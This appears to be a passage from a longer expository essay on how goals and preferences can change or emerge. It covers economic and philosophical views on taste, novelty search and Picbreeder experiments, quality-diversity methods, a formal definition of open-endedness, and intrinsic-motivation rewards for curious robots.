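Herbert Simon held that every "should" rests on another, but he also allowed for goals that appear along the way. In the third edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), he describes "designing without final goals", using oil painting as his model. A painter adds a patch of colour for some purpose, the patch changes the pattern on the canvas, and the new pattern suggests a new purpose. Simon thought that cities develop in a similar way. In his view, the main effect of rebuilding Pittsburgh's decaying centre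 after the Second World War was to show residents that such a place could become attractive, which led to many further projects and changed how people felt about the city. He considered the critics' argument over whether the buildings were beautiful largely beside the point. On this view, a plan's goals serve partly to motivate people to act, and the plan's main legacy is a starting point for successors with goals of their own.

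Simon also claims that a search guided only by very general ideas of interestingness or novelty is entirely feasible, and that scientific discovery works this way. This is compatible with his views about "shoulds", because interestingness ranks the next steps even though it doesn't specify a final goal. It is unclear how much anyone's preferences changed in the Pittsburgh example, since the residents may have wanted a pleasant city all along and learned only that they could have one.

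### Do tastes change, or only skills?

The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) propose in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that almost everything people call a change of taste can be explained without assuming that tastes change. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Their main example comes from the earlier economist Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become.

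In Stigler and Becker's theory, people don't get satisfaction directly from what they buy. They produce it themselves, out of goods, time and skill. A listener's satisfaction is U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation and Z is everything else. The function U never changes. What changes is the listener's "music capital" S, meaning their training and experience. At date j,

M_j = M(t_j, S_j) and S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j)

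Here t is the time spent on music and E is education. Past appreciation adds to S, and a higher S makes each hour of listening more productive. No shop sells music appreciation, but it still has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the listener to produce one more unit:

π_j = w / MP_j − A_j

The wage w is what the listener could have earned in an hour, and MP_j is the extra appreciation that one more hour of listening produces. A_j is the value of the time that listening today will save in later years by building skill.

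Suppose the wage is $20 an hour and A is zero. A beginner who gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening pays $20 per unit, while an experienced listener who gets four units pays $5. Both have the same tastes, but the experienced listener consumes more music appreciation because each unit costs less.

The theory predicts that getting better at appreciating music can lead people to spend either more or less time on it. Suppose each hour comes to produce four times as much appreciation, which quarters the price of appreciation. Listeners who then want 16 times as much appreciation will spend four times as many hours on music, but those who want only twice as much will spend half as many. Past heroin use has the opposite effect, making each dose less effective. If a dose produces only a quarter of the euphoria it once did, euphoria costs four times as much. Users whose demand responds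 weakly to price might cut their euphoria by half, but even that would take twice as much heroin. Stigler and Becker conclude that people become addicted to heroin because their demand is insensitive to price, whereas the usual view is that addiction makes it insensitive. They expect a tax on a harmful drug to have little effect on how much addicts use. They also expect people to spend more time on music when they are young, because they have more years left to benefit from the skill.

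Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can directly prove their thesis, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. Mises Daily objects that they have defined changes of taste out of existence by calling them changes in "consumption capital". Stigler and Becker's own example shows how serious this problem is. At four units per hour, t hours of listening are worth U(4t, Z). A rival economist could use the same formula but say that skill is irrelevant and the listener has come to care four times as much about each hour. Both theories predict the same hours of listening at every wage, so nobody can distinguish between them using records of how people spend their time and money.

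Telling the theories apart requires an independent measure of skill. If Stigler and Becker are right, people should come to want something more only if they get better at enjoying it. A 1980 experiment by the psychologists William Kunst-Wilson and Robert Zajonc seems to contradict this. They repeatedly showed people irregular shapes for a thousandth of a second each, which is too short to see them properly. When people later had to pick the shape they had been shown from a pair, they were right 48% of the time, about what guessing would give. Asked which shape they liked better, they chose the familiar one 60% of the time. So their liking increased without any sign that they recognised the shapes. A defender of fixed tastes could answer that their brains had become quicker at processing those shapes, which is a sort of capital, but if every effect of experience counts as capital, the theory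 no longer rules anything out.

Another test would be to ask someone's earlier and later selves to rank the same experiences, with both fully informed. If only skill has changed, both should prefer an hour of listening with an expert's skill to an hour of television, even though the beginner can't listen that way yet, whereas if tastes have changed, they will still disagree. A retired gambler who plays poker as well as ever but no longer sees the appeal seems to have changed tastes, though Stigler and Becker could suggest that he now has more to lose. Nobody can run this test properly, because a beginner can't know what listening is like for an expert. It may be easier with a robot, since an engineer can check whether its reward calculation has changed or only its skills.

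Not all economists accept that tastes are fixed. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, quotes a 1998 article in which Samuel Bowles argues that markets and other institutions shape people's values, tastes and even personalities.

### Can it be rational to acquire a new end?

The beginner's ignorance also creates a puzzle for philosophers. A person's reasons for pursuing something seem to depend on what they already care about, so somebody who doesn't care about classical music seems to have no reason to start. Coming to care about something new would then always be an accident, or something that other people do to us.

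The philosopher Agnes Callard rejects this conclusion in *Aspiration* (2018). She imagines a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to value music. The student already understands the value of a good grade, but she would think the class had failed if that were all she got from it. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one she knows she doesn't fully grasp yet. Part of it is something she can feel now, such as a wish to impress her teacher. The rest is a placeholder for the better reason she expects to understand later. So if she falls asleep during a symphony, she blames herself and tries again, whereas someone who only wanted entertainment would conclude that the symphony was dull.

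Perhaps, though, the student's existing desires fully explain why she comes to value music. She may already want a richer life, or to be more like people she admires, and have guessed that music would help. Callard's best answer is that a wish for "a richer life" is too vague to tell the student what to listen for, and that she can only find out what it involves by coming to value particular things. That seems right, but it still means she had a vague preference from the start. It is also worrying that the student treats her boredom as a failure to understand, because a recruit to a cult learns to do the same. Neither can tell from their own experience whether there is really anything to appreciate.

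In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argues against instrumentalism, the view that people can reason about how to achieve their ends but not about what their ultimate ends should be. He thinks that people learn what matters in roughly the way they learn which foods are nourishing. They try things, find some of them rewarding, and generalise. Pleasure, like an observation, gives them evidence that something is good. An agent with fixed ends would cope badly in unfamiliar surroundings, because those ends would give it no interest in anything new there. In *On Being Bored Out of Your Mind* (2004), Millgram adds that people often achieve what they set out to do, find it tedious, and so look for something else. Boredom with ultimate ends would be hard to understand if those ends were fixed.

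An instrumentalist can reply that pleasure and boredom guide only people who are already disposed to seek one and avoid the other. That disposition would then be the given preference, and everything people learn to want would be a means of satisfying it. Drawing on his comparison with observation, Millgram can answer that we learn from our eyes without first adopting the premise that they are reliable, so perhaps we can learn from pleasure without first wanting it. The comparison is weaker for mistakes, because people can check a visual impression with a ruler but have no similar way to check whether a slot machine is as worthwhile as it feels. Whichever side is right about people, an engineer who wants a robot to learn in Millgram's way will have to decide which events please the robot and which bore it.

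### Finding a problem in the studio

Liu (1996) describes a dispute among psychologists over whether early discovery programs left out the creative part. Simon and his colleagues wrote programs that, given suitable data and rules of thumb, proved theorems in logic and rediscovered scientific laws, including Kepler's third law and Ohm's law. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi replied that the programmers had already done the hard part by choosing the problem. Newton did not find universal gravitation on a list of problems to solve. Csikszentmihalyi's colleague Jacob Getzels defined the most open kind of problem as one in which the person starts without knowing the problem, the method or the answer.

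Simon accepted that programmers supplied the main problems, but pointed out that his program Logic Theorist also produced some. To prove a theorem, it worked backwards and generated conjectures that would help. These were only means of proving the theorem it had been given, so they don't fully answer Csikszentmihalyi. Liu suggests treating discovering a problem as a separate search that comes before the searches for methods and a solution.

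Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi had tried to observe people finding problems. They studied 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago and published the results in *The Creative Vision* (1976). Working alone, each student had to choose some of 27 objects from one table, arrange them on an empty table beside it and draw them. The researchers recorded how many objects he handled, how closely he examined them and how unusual his choices were. Art experts then rated the drawings without knowing how the students had behaved.

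Students who explored more before drawing tended to make more original drawings, with a correlation of about 0.5. The link with craftsmanship was much weaker. Exploration still had a correlation of about 0.3 with success as an artist seven years later. These figures are imprecise because there were only 31 people. The 95% range is roughly 0.2 to 0.7 for originality and just below zero to about 0.6 for later success. Exploring more may not have caused the better drawings, since more imaginative students may have done both. All of them were art students carrying out an assignment, so the experiment is about how people find a problem within a broad goal they already have.

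### Inventing goals in play

Play comes closer to inventing a goal from nothing. The philosopher Bernard Suits, quoted in The Marginalian (2026), describes games as activities in which people pursue a goal by deliberately inefficient means. A golfer could walk to the hole and drop the ball in, but that wouldn't win the game, because winning requires playing by the rules. A poker player who cheats to get the pot is trying to get money rather than to win. By accepting arbitrary restrictions, people therefore give themselves a goal that didn't exist before.

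Young children do this without anyone explaining it to them. Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz tested four- and five-year-olds in *Not Playing by the Rules* (2023). In one experiment, children who watched someone take needless trouble over an action inferred that the person was playing. In others, the children had to fetch or search for things themselves. They were efficient when the task had a practical purpose, so they could see the easy way, but when they were playing they often chose a harder one.

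These children seem to have wanted something other than the object they were fetching. Chu and Schulz suggest that inventing odd goals and obstacles may help children learn in the long run, because it leads them to problems and ideas they would never meet by being efficient. If so, the children's goals keep changing while an older preference for play or learning persists. The experiments show that children take on extra effort, but they don't establish what the children gain from it.

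Guy Davidson and colleagues studied the goals themselves in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2025) by asking adults to invent single-player games in a virtual room with balls, blocks and other objects. They collected 98 games and translated each into a short program that calculates a score from a record of what the player does. For example, a program might award a point whenever a ball the player threw from beside the door lands in a bin. A goal in this form can have conditions, an order of events and an ending, and it can combine parts of other goals.

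The researchers also built a model that writes new games. It learned to score candidate programs by how much they resembled the human ones rather than corrupted copies of them, and then searched for high-scoring programs of many types. When a generated game was of a type that people had also invented, human judges couldn't distinguish it from a human one. Games of types that no participant had invented did less well. Researchers have since compared human goals with those that language models produce, but Davidson and colleagues' model already shows that a program can write human-looking goals once it has enough human examples to imitate. Its standard for a good game comes from those examples. The adults in the study were also following an instruction to come up with a game.

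### The goal of making a good picture

Perhaps people always have a goal of this loose kind, even when they seem to be making things up as they go. Hertzmann (2022) argues this in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, drawing on artists' accounts and his own experience. A computer scientist, he had written painting algorithms for years before he took up digital painting as a hobby in 2019. He found that he painted quite differently from his algorithms.

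Hertzmann once set out to paint a realistic watercolour of the Radcliffe Camera, a round library in Oxford. It went badly, so he drew ink outlines over it. The result was inaccurate and in a style he hadn't intended, but he liked it. Later he began photographing his subjects and noticed that his paintings looked wrong beside the photographs, but he still preferred the paintings. He concluded that his real goal had been to make a good picture, not a realistic one, and that he worked out what would make a particular picture good while he was painting it.

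His account is partly a reply to Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who invented a method called novelty search and argue that explicit objectives get in the way of discovery. One of their examples is Elvis Presley's sound, which came from playing around in a studio. Hertzmann answers that Elvis and his band were trying to record a good song. The Beatles were also trying to do that when Paul McCartney improvised the beginnings of "Get Back" in 1969. At one point they considered turning it into a protest against anti-immigration policies. If they had released that version, listeners would have assumed that the political message came first.

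Hertzmann's goal of making "a good picture" is vague, but it rules some results out, unlike the claim that the dice-rolling robot aims to do whatever it does. He noticed when the watercolour was failing and changed his method, and he often had trouble deciding whether another change would improve a picture or spoil it. His evidence is weaker on how general this is, because it consists of one amateur's recollections and selected quotations from famous artists.

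The vague goal also leaves much undecided. Hertzmann made four pictures in the same place at about the same time, using different media and techniques, and they came out very different. In optimisation terms, many pictures score about equally well, and the artist's method and luck determine which one gets made. He calls this an underspecified problem. To reproduce it, he proposes a program whose objective is a model of how an artist judges work in progress. The program would choose its strategy fairly freely at first, with considerable randomness, then refine the result in the later stages. He calls building the model of judgement a "grand challenge", though he thinks even a rough one could be useful.

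Some of the accidents changed what Hertzmann wanted from later pictures. He started drawing with a pencil tool only because he once forgot to change the default brush, and found that he loved it. Stigler and Becker could say that he would always have loved it and just hadn't tried it. Hertzmann doesn't try to settle that. He limits his claim to what happens once someone has decided to make a picture, and thinks curiosity and open-ended exploration describe well why people take up painting at all.

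## Can a search do better by dropping its objective?

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, whose account of Elvis was disputed by Hertzmann, base much of their case on computer experiments. In several of these, a program reached a target more often when nobody rewarded it for getting closer.

### Deceptive objectives

Suppose the bell is behind the television, and the robot has to push the cube to the bell. A designer might score each attempt by the straight-line distance between the cube and the bell, with shorter distances scoring higher. The score improves until the cube touches the front of the television, directly opposite the bell. Any small change then lowers the score, because getting round the television means first pushing the cube sideways, further from the bell. A program that keeps only improvements will leave the cube where it is.

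Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if following the objective leads to a dead end like this. One of their examples is a simulated two-legged robot that has to learn to walk. Its first attempts all end in a fall, so a score for distance may reward the controller that makes the robot fall the farthest, which doesn't help it learn to walk. FoAM's reading notes on Stanley and Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* include their example of a woven finger trap, which loosens only when people push their fingers further in.

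An objective can be deceptive even when the preference behind it is sound. The designer could fix the television example by measuring the distance round the television. But this requires knowing where the obstacles are, and Lehman and Stanley argue that nobody knows this for ambitious aims. The people who developed vacuum tubes were not trying to build computers, and someone who wanted a computer in 1850 would have had no reason to work on vacuum tubes. Lehman and Stanley conclude that more ambitious objectives are more deceptive. That seems too strong as a general rule, because AlphaGo achieved the ambitious objective of winning at Go by pursuing it, although training against itself also gave the program opponents that improved as it did.

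### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed rewarding a program for doing something new. Their method is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of controllers, picks some as parents, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. Ordinarily the parents are the controllers that do best on the objective. Novelty search picks them differently:

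1. Run each controller and describe its behaviour in numbers, such as the coordinates of the place where the cube ends up.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Average the distances to those k neighbours to get the controller's novelty.
4. Breed from the most novel controllers, and add a behaviour to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.

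In symbols, the novelty of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours.

Suppose the robot can only push the cube along a line, and the archive contains runs that left it at 0, 1, 2 and 10 cm. With k = 2, a new run that ends at 3 cm is 1 and 2 cm from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1.5. A run that ends at 7 cm scores 4, and one that ends at 12 cm scores 6, so the program gives that run priority for breeding. Once 12 cm is in the archive, another run that ends there scores only 1, and 7 cm becomes the most novel of the three. If the designer had wanted the cube at 4 cm, an objective-based search would have chosen the run that ended at 3 cm every time.

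The method relies on easy behaviours running out. A walking robot can at first do something new by falling in a different direction, but there are only so many ways to fall. Once those run out, a controller has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network controlled the robot, using the distances to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. One version of the algorithm rewarded robots for finishing near the goal. Another rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished, and a control version chose parents at random. Each version had 40 attempts at each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 trial runs per attempt.

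| How the program chose parents | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 runs on average, and the objective-based search needed about 56,000. In the harder maze, the robots rewarded for closeness to the goal ended up in dead ends near it, and rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing at random.

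The comparison is fair in that both scores depend only on where the robot finishes. But describing a run by where it ends also suits a task that consists of reaching a place. The maze is enclosed, so a program that keeps finding new places to stop has a good chance of eventually stopping near the goal. However, Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search still consistently solved mazes when they used a less convenient description of each run, 400 numbers that covered nearly the whole path.

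Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search had an advantage outside these two mazes. In a simulated walking task, its controllers travelled 4.04 metres on average over 50 attempts, against 2.88 for the objective-based search, though novelty search's results varied much more. In 360 randomly generated mazes, novelty search succeeded significantly more often than either of the other versions. It still did worse as the mazes got harder, and none of the versions could reliably solve more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route was over 80 squares. Novelty search also doesn't reward improvements to a solution once it has found one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest using it to find a rough solution and then refining that with an ordinary objective.

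### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder was a website for breeding pictures, like the gallery programs that Boden describes. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating the shade or colour of every point from its position. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more to breed from. They could also publish a picture for others to continue from. Most networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, including cars, butterflies and a skull. The skull took 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The people who picked those ancestors liked them for their own sake and were not trying to breed a skull.

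In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether the same software could find such pictures again when given them as targets. They replaced the visitor with a score for how closely a picture matched the target, increased the population from 15 to 150, and allowed up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
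|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Woolley and Stanley attribute the failure of the objective-based search to deception. The eye's early ancestors look nothing like an eye, so the search would reject them for their low scores, and a more accurate measure of similarity would score them even lower.

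This is good evidence that similarity to the skull is a poor guide to finding it, but it doesn't show that Picbreeder's visitors had a better way of finding skulls. Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from pictures the visitors had already found, and they say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. Picbreeder reliably produced interesting pictures, and Woolley and Stanley suggest judging evolutionary algorithms by whether they do that instead. This is a reasonable standard, but Picbreeder would also fail the old one, which was to produce a particular picture on demand.

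Setting a target also affected the networks. Successful attempts at the simple pattern produced networks with 23 connections on average, whereas the original had 5. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of difference in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They rewrote the skull's network in a standard layered form, without changing what it computed. Then they trained another network with the same layout to copy the skull in the usual way, starting from random connection strengths and adjusting them in small steps to reduce the error. The resulting image looks the same as the original.

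Each neuron's output across the whole image is itself a picture, so Kumar and colleagues could compare the two networks by eye. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the neurons' pictures are disorderly and become symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single connection in the original can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing one in the copy just distorts the picture. If the original network is easier to vary in sensible ways, it is a better starting point for the next picture.

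Kumar and colleagues suspect that large AI models have similar internal disorder, which could make it harder for them to build new ideas from old ones. Their main evidence comes from three small picture networks, and they acknowledge that training a network on many skulls might lead it to represent symmetry properly. They are also unsure what causes the disorder. Picbreeder's software starts with tiny networks and gradually adds to them, which may encourage order, although Woolley and Stanley used the same software with set targets and still got bloated networks.

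The visitors' taste may also explain much of the order. People tend to find symmetry attractive, as Kumar and colleagues point out, so visitors who picked pictures they liked often picked networks with symmetry built in. Woolley and Stanley added a target and removed the people at the same time, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. It would be useful to test a program that is given a target and also rewarded for symmetry along the way.

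### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search combines novelty search with an ordinary objective. Its best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. A designer chooses how to describe behaviour and divides the possible behaviours into cells, such as squares on the table where the cube could stop. The designer also chooses how to score controllers, for example by how little energy they use. The program repeatedly takes a stored controller, alters it slightly, runs it and determines which cell the result belongs in. It stores the new controller if that cell is empty or holds one with a worse score.

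Suppose a push takes the cube to the far corner and uses 20 joules. If no other push has reached that corner, the program keeps it. A push that takes the cube to the near edge uses only 5 joules, but the program discards it if it already has one that does the same with 3. The program therefore uses the score only to choose between pushes with similar results, and an inefficient push can stay long enough to lead to something better. Engineers have used MAP-Elites to give a six-legged robot a collection of gaits that rely on different legs, so that it has alternatives if it is damaged.

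Sometimes the problems evolve as well. A program called POET evolves simulated terrains together with agents that learn to cross them, and periodically moves agents from one terrain to another. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note that the agents eventually cross terrains that are too hard for direct optimisation. A skill an agent learned on one terrain can be what it needs on another.

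### Do these methods search without a preference?

These methods don't need to aim at a particular outcome, but they all rank the options they choose from. On Picbreeder, people did the ranking. Lehman and Stanley say the site had no overall drive apart from its users' wide-ranging preferences, but the search still relied on those preferences.

What a robot learns through novelty search depends largely on how the designer describes behaviour. If the description contains only the cube's final position, the robot will learn to put the cube in many places and may never ring the bell. If it contains only sounds, the robot will learn many ways to ring the bell. If it contains the television picture, every run will look new, even when the robot does nothing. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that the exploration and diversity novelty search achieves both depend on the practitioner's beliefs. *Exploring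 Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls describing behaviour the most challenging part of the method, and proposes adding human judgement because novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

The description also determines what the search samples in the long run. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty Search*, argue that the method eventually behaves like uniform random search among behaviours. This is useful because a designer can't pick behaviours at random directly. The designer can easily pick random numbers for a controller, but many different controllers produce the same behaviour, such as getting stuck in a corner. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) adds that the search favours controllers whose altered copies behave in many different ways.

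But what counts as uniform depends on how the designer describes behaviour. Suppose the table is a circle with a radius of one metre, and the robot can put the cube anywhere on it. If the designer describes behaviour by the cube's position, uniform sampling puts a quarter of the results within half a metre of the centre. Describing it only by the cube's distance from the centre puts half of them there, and neither description is the neutral way to explore the table.

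Hertzmann doubts that open-ended search differs from optimisation. Stanley and Lehman say it does because its objective keeps changing, but Hertzmann thinks it is hard to turn this difference into a distinct kind of algorithm. He points out that novelty search, applied to route-finding, is essentially a variant of the rapidly exploring random tree, a classic goal-directed method that grows branches into unexplored space until one reaches the destination.

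Lehman and Stanley had already replied to the charge that novelty is just another objective. In evolutionary computing, they say, an objective describes the region where the search should end up. Novelty doesn't favour any region, and what counts as novel changes as the search goes on. Calling both "objectives" would hide an important difference. FoAM's notes include their remark that when a search rewards novelty, "better" does not stay "better" over time.

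They are right that the difference matters, but it is between having a goal and having a preference. A diner who always orders whatever they have eaten least recently has no favourite dish, and their ranking of the menu changes every night, but the rule behind the ranking stays the same. Novelty search also follows a fixed rule, chosen by its designers, who wrote in their 2008 paper that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". The maze results are therefore evidence that a program can do better without a goal, but they don't show that it can work without a preference.

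### Novel and learnable to an observer

A definition of open-endedness, like one of creativity, has to require more than novelty. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. The observer sees these things in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E be the average over any randomness. The two conditions are:

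- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who reads another laboratory's papers. The work is novel if, whenever the student stops reading, each later paper is eventually followed by one that would surprise them more. It is learnable if reading more of the earlier papers helps the student predict what comes next.

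A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition. Once the observer has learned how often each shade appears, no later picture is harder to predict than the others. If somebody keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of noise, each switch may be a surprise, but past channels don't help to predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable. Novelty search may eventually fail in the same way as the single noisy channel. If it comes to sample behaviours uniformly, someone who records only where the cube stops will see positions scattered evenly over the table. Once they expect this, later positions will surprise them no more than earlier ones.

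Whether a system is open-ended also depends on what the observer knows and can learn. During its training, AlphaGo kept producing strategies that beat human experts, even those who had studied its earlier strategies, and studying its play made people better at Go. Its successive versions were therefore both novel and learnable to an expert. An average player would eventually be unable to learn from such a strong program, and an oracle that already knew perfect play would never find anything novel in it.

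Whether a system is open-ended also depends on memory and time. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and the later ones will stop making sense. A simulated agent called AdA, which trains on a vast range of tasks, kept acquiring surprising new skills for about a month before levelling off. Hughes and colleagues would call it open-ended over that month but not indefinitely.

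The definition doesn't mention interestingness because Hughes and colleagues leave that to the observer's choice of ℓ. The student tries to predict a paper's methods and ignores its fonts, so a laboratory that published the same result in ever stranger fonts would not seem open-ended to the student. It might seem open-ended to a typographer who tries to predict the fonts. Researchers can still use the definition by choosing an observer and measuring how well it predicts, but they have to fix ℓ before looking at the system. Otherwise the observer could ignore what the system produces and judge its own inventions instead.

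An observer can also be part of the system. Hughes and colleagues call this a proxy observer and suggest using one to guide a system toward things people will find novel and learnable. How well this works depends on whether the proxy's ℓ picks out the features those people care about.

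## How does a curious robot decide what to explore?

The proxy observer that Hughes and colleagues propose has to stand in for people, but a curious robot can be its own, simpler observer. It learns to predict what its actions will make it see and hear, and it gets a reward based on how the learning goes or on what it has experienced so far. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation, and it gives the robot at the table a reason to push the cube or stare at the television before anyone assigns it a task.

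### Learning as children do

Developmental robotics tries to have robots acquire abilities gradually, as children do, through the interaction of their bodies, learning mechanisms and surroundings. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, traces the field's idea of motivation to a problem psychologists had in the 1950s. The leading theory explained behaviour by drives such as hunger, but animals also played with puzzles for no reward and learned actions that did nothing for them except turn on a light. Psychologists came to think that novelty, surprise and having an effect on the world could be rewarding in themselves.

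Baldassarre points out that these motives differ from hunger in their timing. Hunger returns some time after a meal, but an animal's interest in a particular fact tends to disappear for good once the animal has learned it. Food is also useful immediately, while knowledge may not be useful for years. That delay makes it hard to tell whether a robot's curiosity is useful, which is one reason to test robots in separate intrinsic and extrinsic phases.

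Poli and colleagues, whose abstract appears in MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026), tested how 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months explore, then built similar curiosity into neural networks that could choose which of 20 tasks to train on. *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that a virtual robot at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology learned language twice as fast when its designers made it curious. The robot also took playful detours and made toddler-like grammatical mistakes.

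### Five intrinsic rewards

"Curiosity" can mean several different things to a robot. These are the main ones, where r is the reward:

- Novelty: r = 1/√(N(s) + 1), where N(s) is the number of times the robot has already been in state s. A cube position it has seen 3 times earns 1/2, and one it has seen 15 times earns 1/4.
- Prediction error: r = ‖ŝ − s‖, the distance between what the robot predicted it would sense and what it did sense.
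- Learning progress: r = e(before) − e(after), where e is the prediction error before and after the robot learns from an experience.
- Information gain: r = Σ p(h) log₂[p(h)/q(h)], where q(h) and p(h) are the probabilities the robot gives to each hypothesis h before and after an observation.
- Empowerment: 𝓔(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), the most information that the robot's choice of action A can carry about the next state S′. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing among the actions.

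Information gain differs from surprise. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses, that anything hitting the bell rings it and that only the cube does, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It taps the bell with its hand, and the bell rings. The probability of the first hypothesis goes from 0.5 to 1, so the robot gains log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The television's pictures are much harder to predict than the bell, but once the robot knows they are random, another picture doesn't change its beliefs, so it gains 0 bits.

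A robot's empowerment depends on how much its actions can influence what it senses. Suppose the robot has four possible pushes, and in the middle of the table each sends the cube to a different place. Its empowerment there is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the cube is in a corner with raised edges, two of the pushes leave it where it is. The robot can then bring about only three different outcomes, so its empowerment falls to about 1.6 bits. None of the pushes affects the television picture, so a robot that senses only the picture has an empowerment of 0.

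Prediction error, learning progress and information gain measure what the robot knows. Baldassarre puts empowerment in a separate class because it measures a property of the robot's actions and surroundings. He puts visit counts there too, since a robot can count its visits to a place without learning much about it.

### Error or progress?

Suppose the robot tries each of the three objects in turn, three times over, and records how badly it predicts them.

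| | First error | Second error | Third error | Progress each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cube | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bell | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for error will always choose the television, while one rewarded for progress will choose the cube until the error stops falling, for instance at 0.1. By then progress is 0 for all three objects, so the robot has no reason to prefer any of them until something on the table changes.

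The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both kinds of reward in 1991. His first curious agent was rewarded for its prediction error, and his second for the reduction in that error after a step of learning. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) sets out the two formulas side by side.

Schmidhuber later developed the second idea into a theory of creativity. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he proposes rewarding an agent for how much better its predictor gets at predicting everything it has observed so far. A single discovery can improve many predictions at once. Suppose the robot needs 8,000 bits to store a record of its pushes, and then notices that the cube always slides twice as far on the polished half of the table. If this rule lets it store the same record in 5,000 bits, its reward is the 3,000 bits saved. Schmidhuber thinks good art similarly connects patterns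 that had seemed unrelated, which surprises people at first but eventually bores them.

This explains why a piece of music can be confusing, then absorbing and then dull. It is less good at explaining why someone still loves a favourite record the five-hundredth time they play it. Schmidhuber could answer that they are still noticing new details, and some listeners probably are, but others just seem to like the sound.

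### The Playground Experiment

The best-known test of learning progress used Sony's robot dog, AIBO. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) put the dog on a baby's play mat with toys. It could turn its head to look at them, swipe at them with a paw, or crouch and bite them. Its sensors detected when an object was in view, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it. It got no reward for biting or hitting anything.

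The algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works roughly as follows:

1. Record each experience: what the robot sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
2. When a group of experiences gets too large, split it into two groups, so that the results within each are as similar as possible. Each group has its own predictor.
3. Calculate each group's learning progress, P = ē(t − τ) − ē(t). Here ē(t) is the group's average recent error and ē(t − τ) is the same average from τ steps earlier.
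4. Usually choose an action from the group with the highest P, and occasionally choose one at random, so that the robot sometimes returns to things it has been ignoring.

The groups keep the robot from counting a change of activity as progress. If the table robot watched the television and then rang the bell, its error would fall from 0.9 to 0.1. If it compared each error with the one before, it would count this as a large improvement, although it had learned nothing. Comparing errors only within each group gives the correct progress of 0.

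The dog began by moving more or less at random. It then went through periods of concentrating on one kind of action, such as looking around or biting, paying little attention to what was in front of it. Later it aimed its bites at the toy it could bite and its swipes at the toy it could hit. An earlier paper on the project, *The Playground Experiment* by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, stresses that nobody had programmed this order. Oudeyer's slides for *Open-ended (re-)search in developmental and evolutionary systems* present the results as an example of both regularity and diversity, because the broad sequence tends to recur but individual runs differ.

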